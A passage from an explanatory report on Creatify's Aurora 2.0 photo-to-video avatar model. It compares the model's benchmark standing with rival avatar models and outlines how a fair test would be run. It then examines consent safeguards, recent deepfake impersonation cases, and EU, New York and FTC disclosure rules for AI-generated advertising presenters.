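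| Argil image avatar | 3.46 | 80.9% |
| OmniHuman v2 | 3.32 | 80.8% |
| Creatify Aurora, version not stated | 3.29 | 84.3% |
| Akool Talking Photo | 3.19 | 86.4% |
| Hedra Character 3 | 3.16 | 88.2% |
| Colossyan NEO 1 | 1.59 | 98.1% |
| D-ID V2 Talks | 1.48 | 97.9% |

Aurora loses 84.3% of its pairs against Avatar 6, which puts it about 292 Elo points behind. For pairs that aren't in the table, the same formula estimates that viewers would prefer Fabric to Aurora about 70% of the time and OmniHuman v2 to Aurora about 56% of the time. Aurora therefore seems to be in a close middle group, clearly behind the top two models and far ahead of the last two.

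HeyGen gives version numbers for Fabric, OmniHuman and several others, but writes only "Creatify Aurora". Creatify sold its first model under that name for about a year, so the entry is probably Aurora 1.0. If so, the ranking shows where Creatify stood before version 2.0, not whether the new model has caught up. HeyGen also had an interest in the result, although its table shows a rival winning three pairs in ten, which suggests that it wasn't only trying to flatter itself.

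HeyGen lists another Creatify product, "AI Avatar v1", among those that start from footage of a person. Avatar 6 beat it in 93.3% of comparisons. AI Avatar v1 is listed separately from Aurora, so this result doesn't show how good either Aurora version is. In the same list, Avatar 6 beat the general video model Kling 4.0 in only 54.9% of comparisons, so a specialised avatar model no longer has much of an advantage over the best general ones.

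ImagineArt, which sells AI image and video tools, said in a post on X on 28 November 2026 that its Frame 1.0 avatar model ranked first overall against HeyGen, VEED, OmniHuman and Creatify on 18 measures, with no frozen-lip frames and the lowest lip-sync mismatch. This comes from VQV.me's summary of the post, *ImagineArt launches Frame 1.0 AI avatar model* (2026). The summary doesn't name the Aurora version or explain the method, and no fuller account has turned up.

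"First overall on 18 measures" is a weaker claim than first on each of them. The overall winner depends on which measures ImagineArt chose and how it combined them. If ten of the 18 concerned the lips, for example, a model with excellent lip sync and poor hands could come first. Counting frozen-lip frames can also mislead, because an avatar that kept moving its lips during pauses, when real people stop moving theirs, would get a perfect score.

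Synthesia's buyer's guide, *Best AI avatar generator*, is more favorable to Creatify, ranking it best for social media ads that look like ordinary users' videos. Synthesia ranks itself first for corporate training. The guide scores whole products on five criteria, so Creatify's ranking could reflect its templates and editing tools as much as its avatars.

### Is Aurora 2.0 on Avatar Arena?

HeyGen also advertises Avatar 6 as ranked first on "Avatar Arena" and links to newmeasure.ai. It isn't clear who runs that ranking, how it collects votes or whether it includes Aurora 2.0. At least two other pieces of work use the same name, but no evidence connects them to the site.

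*Avatar Arena*, an open-source project by the GitHub user jluk, shows visitors two videos made from the same script without naming the makers. Visitors vote for one or declare a tie, and the votes produce an Elo-type ranking with margins of error. The project lists only HeyGen, Synthesia and Google Vids, so it doesn't compare Aurora with them. Its published code keeps the votes in temporary memory, so restarting the server would erase them.

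The other is a benchmarking programme for live avatars. In May 2026, Avatar Arena (2026) compared Tavus with Anam, another maker of live avatars, in a study that Tavus paid for. Each of 80 participants had a short video call with both avatars in random order, and learned the companies' names only after answering. Fifty preferred Tavus and 30 preferred Anam. Aurora couldn't have been included because it produces finished videos and can't hold a conversation.

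The study is still a good example of disclosure. Avatar Arena names the sponsor, the model versions and the settings, explains why it excluded one of 81 submissions, and notes that its single storytelling task may not represent other uses. It also gives exact p-values, so readers can apply a stricter standard. Participants answered four comparison questions, and Tavus won all four at the usual 5% threshold. After a standard correction for asking four questions, only the preference for talking to Tavus again, at 65%, remains significant.

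### How the limits compare

Aurora 2.0 costs about 14 cents per second at 720p on Creatify's Starter plan. We found no comparable price for the rivals below, so the table covers only their inputs, limits, and scores in HeyGen's single-photo test.

| Model | Starts from | Longest video | Highest resolution | HeyGen's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora 2.0 | One photo and audio | 59.7 seconds, or 14.375 at 2K | 2K | 3.29 for an unstated version |
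| HeyGen Avatar 6 | Photo or footage | Not found | 2K | 4.00 |
| KlingAvatar 2.0 | One picture, audio and text | 5 minutes | Not found | Not tested |
| OmniHuman v2 | One photo and speech | Not found | Not found | 3.32 |
| VEED Fabric 1.0 | One photo and speech | Not found | Not found | 3.68 |
| Synthesia Express-3 | Ready-made or personal avatar | Not found | Not found | Not tested by that name |
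| ImagineArt Frame 1.0 | The user's own likeness or a ready-made avatar | 3 minutes | Not found | Not tested |

Aurora is limited to one-minute videos, while KlingAvatar 2.0 and Frame 1.0 could each make a three-minute lesson in one piece. The limit for KlingAvatar 2.0 comes from its developers' 2025 paper, and Kling's commercial service may set a different one. HeyGen describes every frame of Avatar 6's 2K video as "native", meaning that the model doesn't enlarge a smaller picture. Creatify doesn't make this claim about Aurora 2.0.

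Synthesia, which offers more than 240 ready-made characters, is the least direct competitor in the table. A company that wants the same presenter in hundreds of training videos may care more about that library than about animating a new photo.

### What a fair test would need

A tester has to request `aurora_v2` by name, because otherwise the results may come from Aurora 1.0. When comparing the two versions, the tester should also fix and report the guidance scale for Aurora 1.0. Ali recommends adjusting it when a performance goes wrong, so a bad setting for 1.0 could make 2.0 look better than it is.

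Every model should receive the same photo, recording and prompt. The people in the photos should also record the script on camera, so viewers can compare the results with real footage. Some photos should show closed lips and others a smile, to test how well each model generates teeth that the photo doesn't show. Friends of the people in the photos are the best judges of likeness.

Developers shouldn't be able to prepare for the exact faces in the test. Microsoft's *CVPR 2025 Photorealistic Avatar Challenge*, the rules of a research competition, therefore gives entrants five sample subjects at the start and the final test set only a week before the deadline. It also specifies the file format and compression of the entries, so that no model looks sharper just because its files are larger.

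The test script can make faults easier to see. Higgsfield, which sells AI video tools, wrote one with words like "before", "Monday" and "budget", which require the lips to close fully. It also includes a spoken number and a run of short phrases that shows whether the avatar can hold a pause. For Aurora 2.0, a tester should add a song and several languages, since Creatify advertises both. The tester should also include some clips of nearly a minute and rate the first and last five seconds separately to detect identity drift.

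Users of Aurora 2.0 can't set the random starting point, so one video is weak evidence of the model's quality. The tester should make several from each set of inputs and keep them all, including those with odd-looking hands. If the tester kept only the best one, the result would depend partly on how many videos they made.

A tester needs more pairs to detect a smaller difference. If viewers truly prefer one model 64% of the time, about 100 independent pairs give an 80% chance of detecting that preference. If they truly prefer it 55% of the time, the same chance requires about 780 pairs. Extra votes on the same pair help less than new pairs because they repeat the same photo and script.

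Generating 100 twenty-second clips with Aurora 2.0 at 720p would cost about $277 at the Starter rate. Making the rivals' clips and paying viewers would add to that, but a magazine, a university group or Creatify could afford a test of this size.

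## Consent, impersonation and disclosure

Aurora 2.0 needs only one photo of a person, and anyone who has the photo can upload it. When Creatify announced the first Aurora model, it said a casual smartphone picture was enough. Many people have a picture that good on a company website or social media profile, so a stranger could make a talking video of them without their knowledge. The voice comes from a separate audio clip and can be that of the person in the photo, an actor's or synthetic.

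A filmed presenter agrees to each script by performing it, but a user can make an avatar speak a new script a year later without involving the person in the photo. Consent to the use of a photo therefore has to cover scripts that have not been written yet.

### Who is in the picture

If the lamp seller wants to use an employee's headshot, the employee has to agree. New York, for example, requires written consent before an advertiser uses a living person's picture or voice. The photographer may have to agree too, because photographers often own the copyright in their pictures. A useful written agreement with the employee names the products, the channels and an end date, and lets the employee approve each script.

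When a portrait is AI-generated, there is nobody to ask for consent. It could still resemble a real person by accident, which a reverse image search may catch. The bigger problem is that viewers may mistake an invented presenter for a real customer.

The most serious cases involve a real person who hasn't agreed, such as a celebrity, a doctor or a former employee. Dead people can't agree either, but Creatify's developer FAQ lists "legacy photos" among the things Aurora is great for, and the company proposed lessons from Albert Einstein in its launch announcement. A family that animates an old portrait for a birthday is unlikely to upset anyone, but an advertiser who wants to use Einstein's likeness may need permission from whoever controls the rights to it.

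Aurora receives the same two files in all these cases, so Creatify would have to ask the user for more information or check the picture to tell the cases apart.

### What Creatify, ElevenLabs and Runware require

Creatify's developer FAQ tells customers to obey likeness laws, not to impersonate anyone without consent, and to disclose AI-generated content when required. This guidance covers the whole API, including Aurora 2.0, but compliance depends on the customer's honesty. Creatify's request format for Aurora has no field for a consent form or a statement that the person depicted agreed.

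On its ethics page, Creatify says customers can create a custom avatar only with the explicit consent of the person shown, "following a rigorous procedure", and that it deletes the person's data and likeness if that person changes their mind. It doesn't mention Aurora there. The promise better fits Creatify's other kind of custom avatar, which it builds from footage and keeps in the customer's account. An Aurora user uploads a photo for a single job, so there may be no stored avatar to delete. Even if Creatify deleted its own copy of an Aurora video, the customer would still have the download.

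Creatify also says it combines automatic filters with human oversight to prevent harmful content, but it doesn't explain what the filters look for or whether they run on Aurora jobs. In its changelog, Creatify promises refunds for "failed and rejected tasks" on products including Aurora. This may mean that filters screen Aurora jobs, but Creatify could also reject a task for another reason, such as an unreadable file.

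Customers who use Aurora 2.0 through ElevenLabs must accept its *Image & Video Terms* (2026), which forbid generating the likeness of anyone under 18. ElevenLabs can allow exceptions for purposes such as education and journalism. Users may also have to follow the model maker's rules, so Creatify's ban on impersonation probably applies on ElevenLabs too.

ElevenLabs enforces its rules mainly by responding to violations. Under its *Prohibited Use Policy* (2026), last updated in October, even a failed attempt to break the rules is a violation. ElevenLabs can remove the content or close the account, and the user can appeal. It has a special form for people whose voice someone has used without consent, but a person whose face appears in an Aurora video would apparently have to use the general form. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms, recorded an earlier ElevenLabs rule against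 impersonating real people's voices, including those of public figures, without their consent.

Neither company documents a technical block on famous faces for Aurora 2.0, though some competing services refused pictures of celebrities in HeyGen's tests of Avatar V.

If the user shares a video publicly through ElevenLabs, the company gets a broad licence to reuse it, including in its own marketing, and can pass that right on to others. The user can later stop new uses by third parties but can't cancel those already under way. An employee who agreed only to appear in one lamp advertisement has not agreed to this reuse, so the lamp seller should leave public sharing off unless the employee's agreement covers it.

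Runware, the developer platform that offers the older Aurora models, documents the clearest technical checks of the three. Developers can have the prompt and photo screened before generation, and Runware rejects flagged requests without charging for them. For a small fee, it can also check the finished video, either at key frames or in full. Both checks are optional, and neither covers the audio recording, which contains everything the avatar will say. Runware doesn't claim that the checks can recognise a person or confirm consent. An ordinary headshot contains nothing that a filter for violent or sexual images is meant to catch, even if the person in it never agreed to its use.

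| Safeguard | Kind | Does it cover Aurora 2.0? |
|---|---|---|
| Creatify: no impersonation without consent | Guidance to customers | Yes, on Creatify's programming interface |
| Creatify: explicit consent for custom avatars | Company promise | Unclear |
| Creatify: filters and human oversight | Technical check and human review, without details | Unclear |
| ElevenLabs: no likeness of anyone under 18 | Contract | Yes |
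| ElevenLabs: removal of content and closure of accounts | Contract, enforced case by case | Yes |
| Runware: screening of prompts, photos and frames | Optional technical check | Documented only for older models |
| Watermark or origin data in the video file | Technical | Not documented |

The rows that definitely cover Aurora 2.0 all contain rules for the user. These rules give Creatify and ElevenLabs grounds to act against someone who breaks them, usually after the video has been made.

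Voice services have had the same weakness. In March 2025 the American non-profit Consumer Reports tested six voice-cloning products and found that four, including ElevenLabs', had no technical way to ensure that the speaker had agreed. ElevenLabs may have changed its process since. A convincing impersonation made with Aurora needs both a voice and a face, so a good consent check on either would make it harder.

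### Asking the person on camera

HeyGen uses a much stronger check for avatars made from footage. According to HeyGen's *Recording your Consent Video*, the person shown has to record a live statement with a webcam or phone. They have under 30 seconds to read aloud a set text, which sometimes includes a code. A customer making an avatar of someone else can send that person a QR code so they can record the statement remotely. HeyGen rejects the avatar if the face in the statement doesn't match the footage, or if the statement is a recording of a screen. Only its largest customers may upload a file instead of recording live.

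A live statement is good evidence that the person took part and knew about the avatar, but it can't show that they would agree to every later script. HeyGen's *Content Moderation Policy* partly deals with this by making customers responsible for having consent to each use of the avatar and letting the person shown request its removal at any time.

HeyGen may be no stricter than Creatify on single photos. It requires a consent video for "video-based" avatars, but its newest model can also start from one photo. HeyGen's *Create avatar consent* shows that developers can send a person to a consent page, though it isn't clear that every photo avatar needs this step.

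Customers who want an avatar made from footage send Creatify 15 seconds to five minutes of video and a consent video. Creatify usually reviews the request within 24 hours and can reject it. Creatify's technical reference, *Create a Custom Avatar*, includes a field for the consent video but doesn't mark it as required, so the strength of the check probably depends on the reviewer. Creatify could extend this process to photos of real people.

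A consent video would be difficult to require because Aurora also accepts images of invented people, who can't record one. Creatify would need an exemption for AI-generated portraits, and a dishonest user could claim it for a real photo. The requirement would also slow down honest customers, many of whom chose Aurora because one photo was enough.

OpenAI took a middle course with its Sora video app. *Creating with Sora safely* says users could upload photos of family and friends after attesting that everyone shown had agreed. OpenAI applied stricter limits to these videos, with the strictest for images of children, and always added a watermark. Users can easily attest falsely, but they can't later claim they didn't know the rule. Even if the attestation was false, viewers can tell from the watermark that the video is AI-generated.

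### Recent cases of impersonation

In December 2025 the British fact-checking charity Full Fact reported on videos that used the faces of real doctors to sell food supplements. One of the doctors was David Taylor-Robinson, a professor of public health at the University of Liverpool. Someone had altered footage of his public appearances to make him seem to recommend menopause products, though menopause isn't his field. TikTok took about six weeks to remove the videos after he complained.

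This case is close to Creatify's market because the videos were in effect advertisements. It also shows why a dishonest seller would want a professional's likeness. Viewers had reason to trust a professor of public health, and the seller gained that trust without paying for it or testing the product.

Days before Ireland's presidential election in October 2025, a fake news bulletin circulated on Facebook in which the candidate Catherine Connolly appeared to withdraw. She stayed in the race and won. Even a few hours of circulation just before a vote can do damage, so removing a false video after someone reports it is weak protection in an election.

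In March 2025 a finance director in Singapore transferred about $499,000 after a video call with people who looked like the company's senior managers. The police said the callers had used deepfakes, and the authorities recovered the money. Aurora 2.0 couldn't have run a live call, but it could fake a recorded message from a chief executive. A company that gets an unusual payment request by video should therefore confirm it through another channel.

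None of these cases has a known link to Aurora, and they are not evidence of how common such videos are. Americans reported losing $2.95 billion to impostor scams in 2024, according to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), but that total includes scams by ordinary phone call and text message, with no separate figure for generated videos.

### What advertisers have to disclose

Most of Creatify's customers want an advertisement that looks like a post by an ordinary user, and aren't trying to impersonate anyone. In the guide for Aurora 1.0, Ali describes such selfie-style videos as "Hard to distinguish from real creator content" and includes a prompt for an "enthusiastic product review". Advertisers value this resemblance, which is also why disclosure rules apply.

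| Rule | Who has to act | What they have to do | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, marking | The company that provides the model | Put a machine-readable mark in the output | Since 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| EU AI Act, labelling | The advertiser | Tell viewers clearly that the video is AI-generated | By the time they first see it, since 2 August 2026 |
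| New York's synthetic performer law | Whoever produces or creates the ad and knows it has a synthetic performer | Disclose the performer conspicuously in the ad | From 9 June 2026 |
| FTC rule on reviews and testimonials | The advertiser | Not use a testimonial from someone who doesn't exist or never used the product | Since October 2024 |
| TikTok's advertising rules, as of 2025 | The advertiser | Label realistic AI-generated content | When the ad runs |
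| Meta's advertising rules, as of 2025 | Mostly Meta | Label ads made with Meta's own AI tools | When the ad runs |

The EU's AI Act gives separate duties to providers, who develop an AI system or sell it under their own name, and deployers, who use it professionally. Creatify is based in California but counts as a provider if people use its videos in the EU. The advertiser is the deployer. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, a company remains the deployer when a freelancer runs the software on its behalf. Someone who makes a birthday video for a friend has no duty under the Act, but an individual who regularly earns money from such videos does.

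Shortly before the rules began to apply, the EU gave systems that were already on the market until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output, through a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus (Ropes & Gray, *You talkin' to me*). Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) confirms that newer systems got no extra time. Aurora 1.0 qualified for the delay, but Aurora 2.0 probably didn't, since Creatify documented it in October. Both dates have now passed, so new videos from either model need a mark.

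Creatify doesn't say whether or how it marks Aurora 2.0 videos. Two common methods are origin data, such as Content Credentials, which is a signed record in the file of how it was made, and an invisible watermark, which is a pattern in the picture that software can detect. Origin data can disappear when someone edits the video in a program that doesn't preserve it, whereas a good watermark survives ordinary editing. Users can check the final file in a Content Credentials viewer, but an empty result wouldn't rule out a watermark.

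A mark of either kind helps platforms recognise AI-generated videos, including those whose makers hide the fact, but it does little to identify the maker. The European Commission (2026) explains in its guidelines on Article 50 that marking concerns how content was made, not who made it, and that providers shouldn't process information about the creator for this purpose.

According to ClipJury (2026), a site that reviews video tools, Creatify adds a visible watermark to videos from free accounts and removes it for paying customers. Even when it is present, the Creatify logo wouldn't tell most viewers that the presenter is generated.

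The advertiser's duty applies to "deep fakes", which the Commission interprets to include videos of invented people as well as real ones, as long as the person could plausibly exist. Its guidelines explicitly include realistic AI-generated human avatars. The video for the lamp therefore needs a label whether the presenter is invented or is a real employee who agreed to appear. A video of a talking dragon doesn't need one, because nobody would mistake the dragon for a real animal.

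The Commission considers the audience's expectations, and gives the special effects in a film as an example of content that is unlikely to mislead. An ad that imitates a customer's selfie is designed to make viewers expect a real customer speaking without a script. An advertiser would therefore find it hard to argue that viewers know ads use actors and scripts, and Ali's description of the format would make that argument even harder to win.

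Viewers have to be able to see or hear the label without a special tool, so the hidden mark in the file isn't enough. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) presents the EU's voluntary code as a set of practical steps for meeting these duties. eWeek's *EU Sets Rules Roadmap for Deepfake, AI Content Labels* reports that the code comes with official icons, and that video labels must appear at the start and at intervals. In a 20-second advertisement, the simplest solution is to leave the label on screen throughout. Companies that don't sign the code have to show that they comply in another way, and may get more questions from regulators.

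National authorities do most of the enforcement, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Gleiss Lutz, a German law firm, notes that accidental dissemination outside the deployer's control isn't enough to trigger the duties. A shop in Texas that advertises only to Texans therefore shouldn't become subject to them just because someone in Berlin reposts its video.

New York's law, which the governor signed in December 2025, covers a narrower group of presenters than the EU's. It applies to a "synthetic performer", a generated figure that gives the impression of a human performance but isn't recognisable as any identifiable real performer. That includes the invented lamp presenter but not a recognisable avatar of a real actor, which falls under the state's consent rules. The law also exempts advertisements that use AI only to translate a human performer's words, so a company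 can dub its real spokesperson into Spanish without this notice. The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one, which is small for a national brand but would wipe out the savings of a small shop.

The FTC's rule bans testimonials that misrepresent whether the speaker exists, whether they used the product, or what happened when they did. The FTC said when it adopted the rule that this includes AI-generated fake reviews. The rule doesn't set out a label that an advertiser could add to comply. Courts can impose penalties of more than $50,000 per violation on companies that knowingly break it. An avatar presenting a product counts as a testimonial only when viewers are likely to think that a customer is describing a real experience.

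In 2025, TikTok's advertising rules required a label on realistic AI-generated images, video and sound. Advertisers could switch on TikTok's own label when they uploaded the ad or add a clear notice themselves. TikTok also reads Content Credentials and can label a video automatically when it finds them. Meta put its "AI info" label on ads made with its own generative tools, and required advertisers to disclose realistic AI content mainly in ads about politics and social issues. A lamp advertisement made with Aurora would therefore have needed a label on TikTok but perhaps not on Facebook, although the law could still require one. Both companies change these rules often, so advertisers should check the current version before a campaign.

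### An invented customer for a skin cream

Suppose a small company wants to advertise a skin cream in New York and Germany. It generates a portrait of a woman in her forties, names her Laura, and uploads a 20-second recording to Aurora 2.0: "I had red cheeks for years. I've used this cream for three weeks, and look at me now." The prompt asks for a bathroom selfie with a slight camera shake.

Laura doesn't exist and has never used the cream, so the video breaks the FTC's rule on both counts. Even if the company adds "AI-generated" in small type in the corner, a viewer might think only that someone had touched up the picture, and still believe that Laura used the cream for three weeks. If the company makes ten versions with different opening lines, each one is a false testimonial.

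In New York, the company must also disclose that Laura is a synthetic performer. In Germany, it has to label the video as AI-generated from the first moment, and Creatify has to mark the file. The label wouldn't make the German version lawful, because EU consumer law separately prohibits false customer endorsements. More generally, according to the Commission's guidelines, a label has no effect on whether the content is legal.

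Laura's clear cheeks come from the portrait and the model, and would look the same whatever the jar contained. The line "look at me now" presents a generated face as evidence that the cream works. Even an honest label can't correct that claim, so the company has to remove it.

A lawful version is possible. Laura could say, "This cream is fragrance-free and costs $18. Here's how to apply it." She would no longer claim to be a customer, and the company can prove both claims about the cream. With "AI-generated presenter" on screen for the whole 20 seconds, the advertisement should meet the EU's labelling duty, New York's law and TikTok's 2025 rule. The company should also check that the cream's texture and the label on the jar match the real product, since the model may have invented them.

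If the company wants a testimonial, it needs a real customer. That person could write down their honest experience, record it, and agree in writing to an avatar made from their photo. In the EU, the video would still need a label because it shows a performance that never took place. The company also couldn't use the avatar's skin to show the product's results. Given these restrictions, it may be easier to ask the customer to film themselves.

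### The argument over synthetic performers

The industry's best argument is that Aurora 2.0 gives more people access to video advertising. A 20-second ad made with it costs a few dollars at 720p. Ali writes that Aurora "removes the barrier entirely" for people who have passed on video ads because of cost or complexity. That is an exaggeration, since someone still has to write a good script, but the low cost does help a shop that could never have hired an actor. No performer loses work if the shop would otherwise have made no video.

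Translation is another benefit. A small exporter can present the same product in five languages without filming five times, and the lips will match each recording if the model works as advertised. The original presenter could also benefit by charging for each additional language.

Performers answer that large advertisers get the same tools, and Creatify's customers include companies that could afford actors. SAG-AFTRA, the union for American screen actors, supported New York's law. When a company promoted an invented actress called Tilly Norwood in September 2025, the union objected that she was made with a program trained on countless performers' work without permission or pay. Creatify hasn't published what it trained Aurora on, so it is unknown whether the same objection applies. The company says it pays the actors behind its ready-made avatars and has their written consent. That is fair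 to those actors, but it doesn't cover the people in the training videos.

For consumer groups, the main issue is trust. The law firm Lewis Silkin warns in *The EU's new AI labelling rules* (2026) of a "trust drought", in which audiences begin to doubt everything they see online. It quotes a celebrity manager's claim that AI makes 40% to 60% of the content from some big brands. That is one person's estimate and may be far too high. But if people become more suspicious, honest sellers will suffer too, because viewers will doubt even their real customers.

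Most of the industry's arguments for avatars still apply when the avatars are labelled, because they remain as cheap, speak as many languages and are as available to small shops. A label only removes the advantage of viewers mistaking the avatar for a satisfied customer, and neither low cost nor easy translation justifies keeping that advantage.
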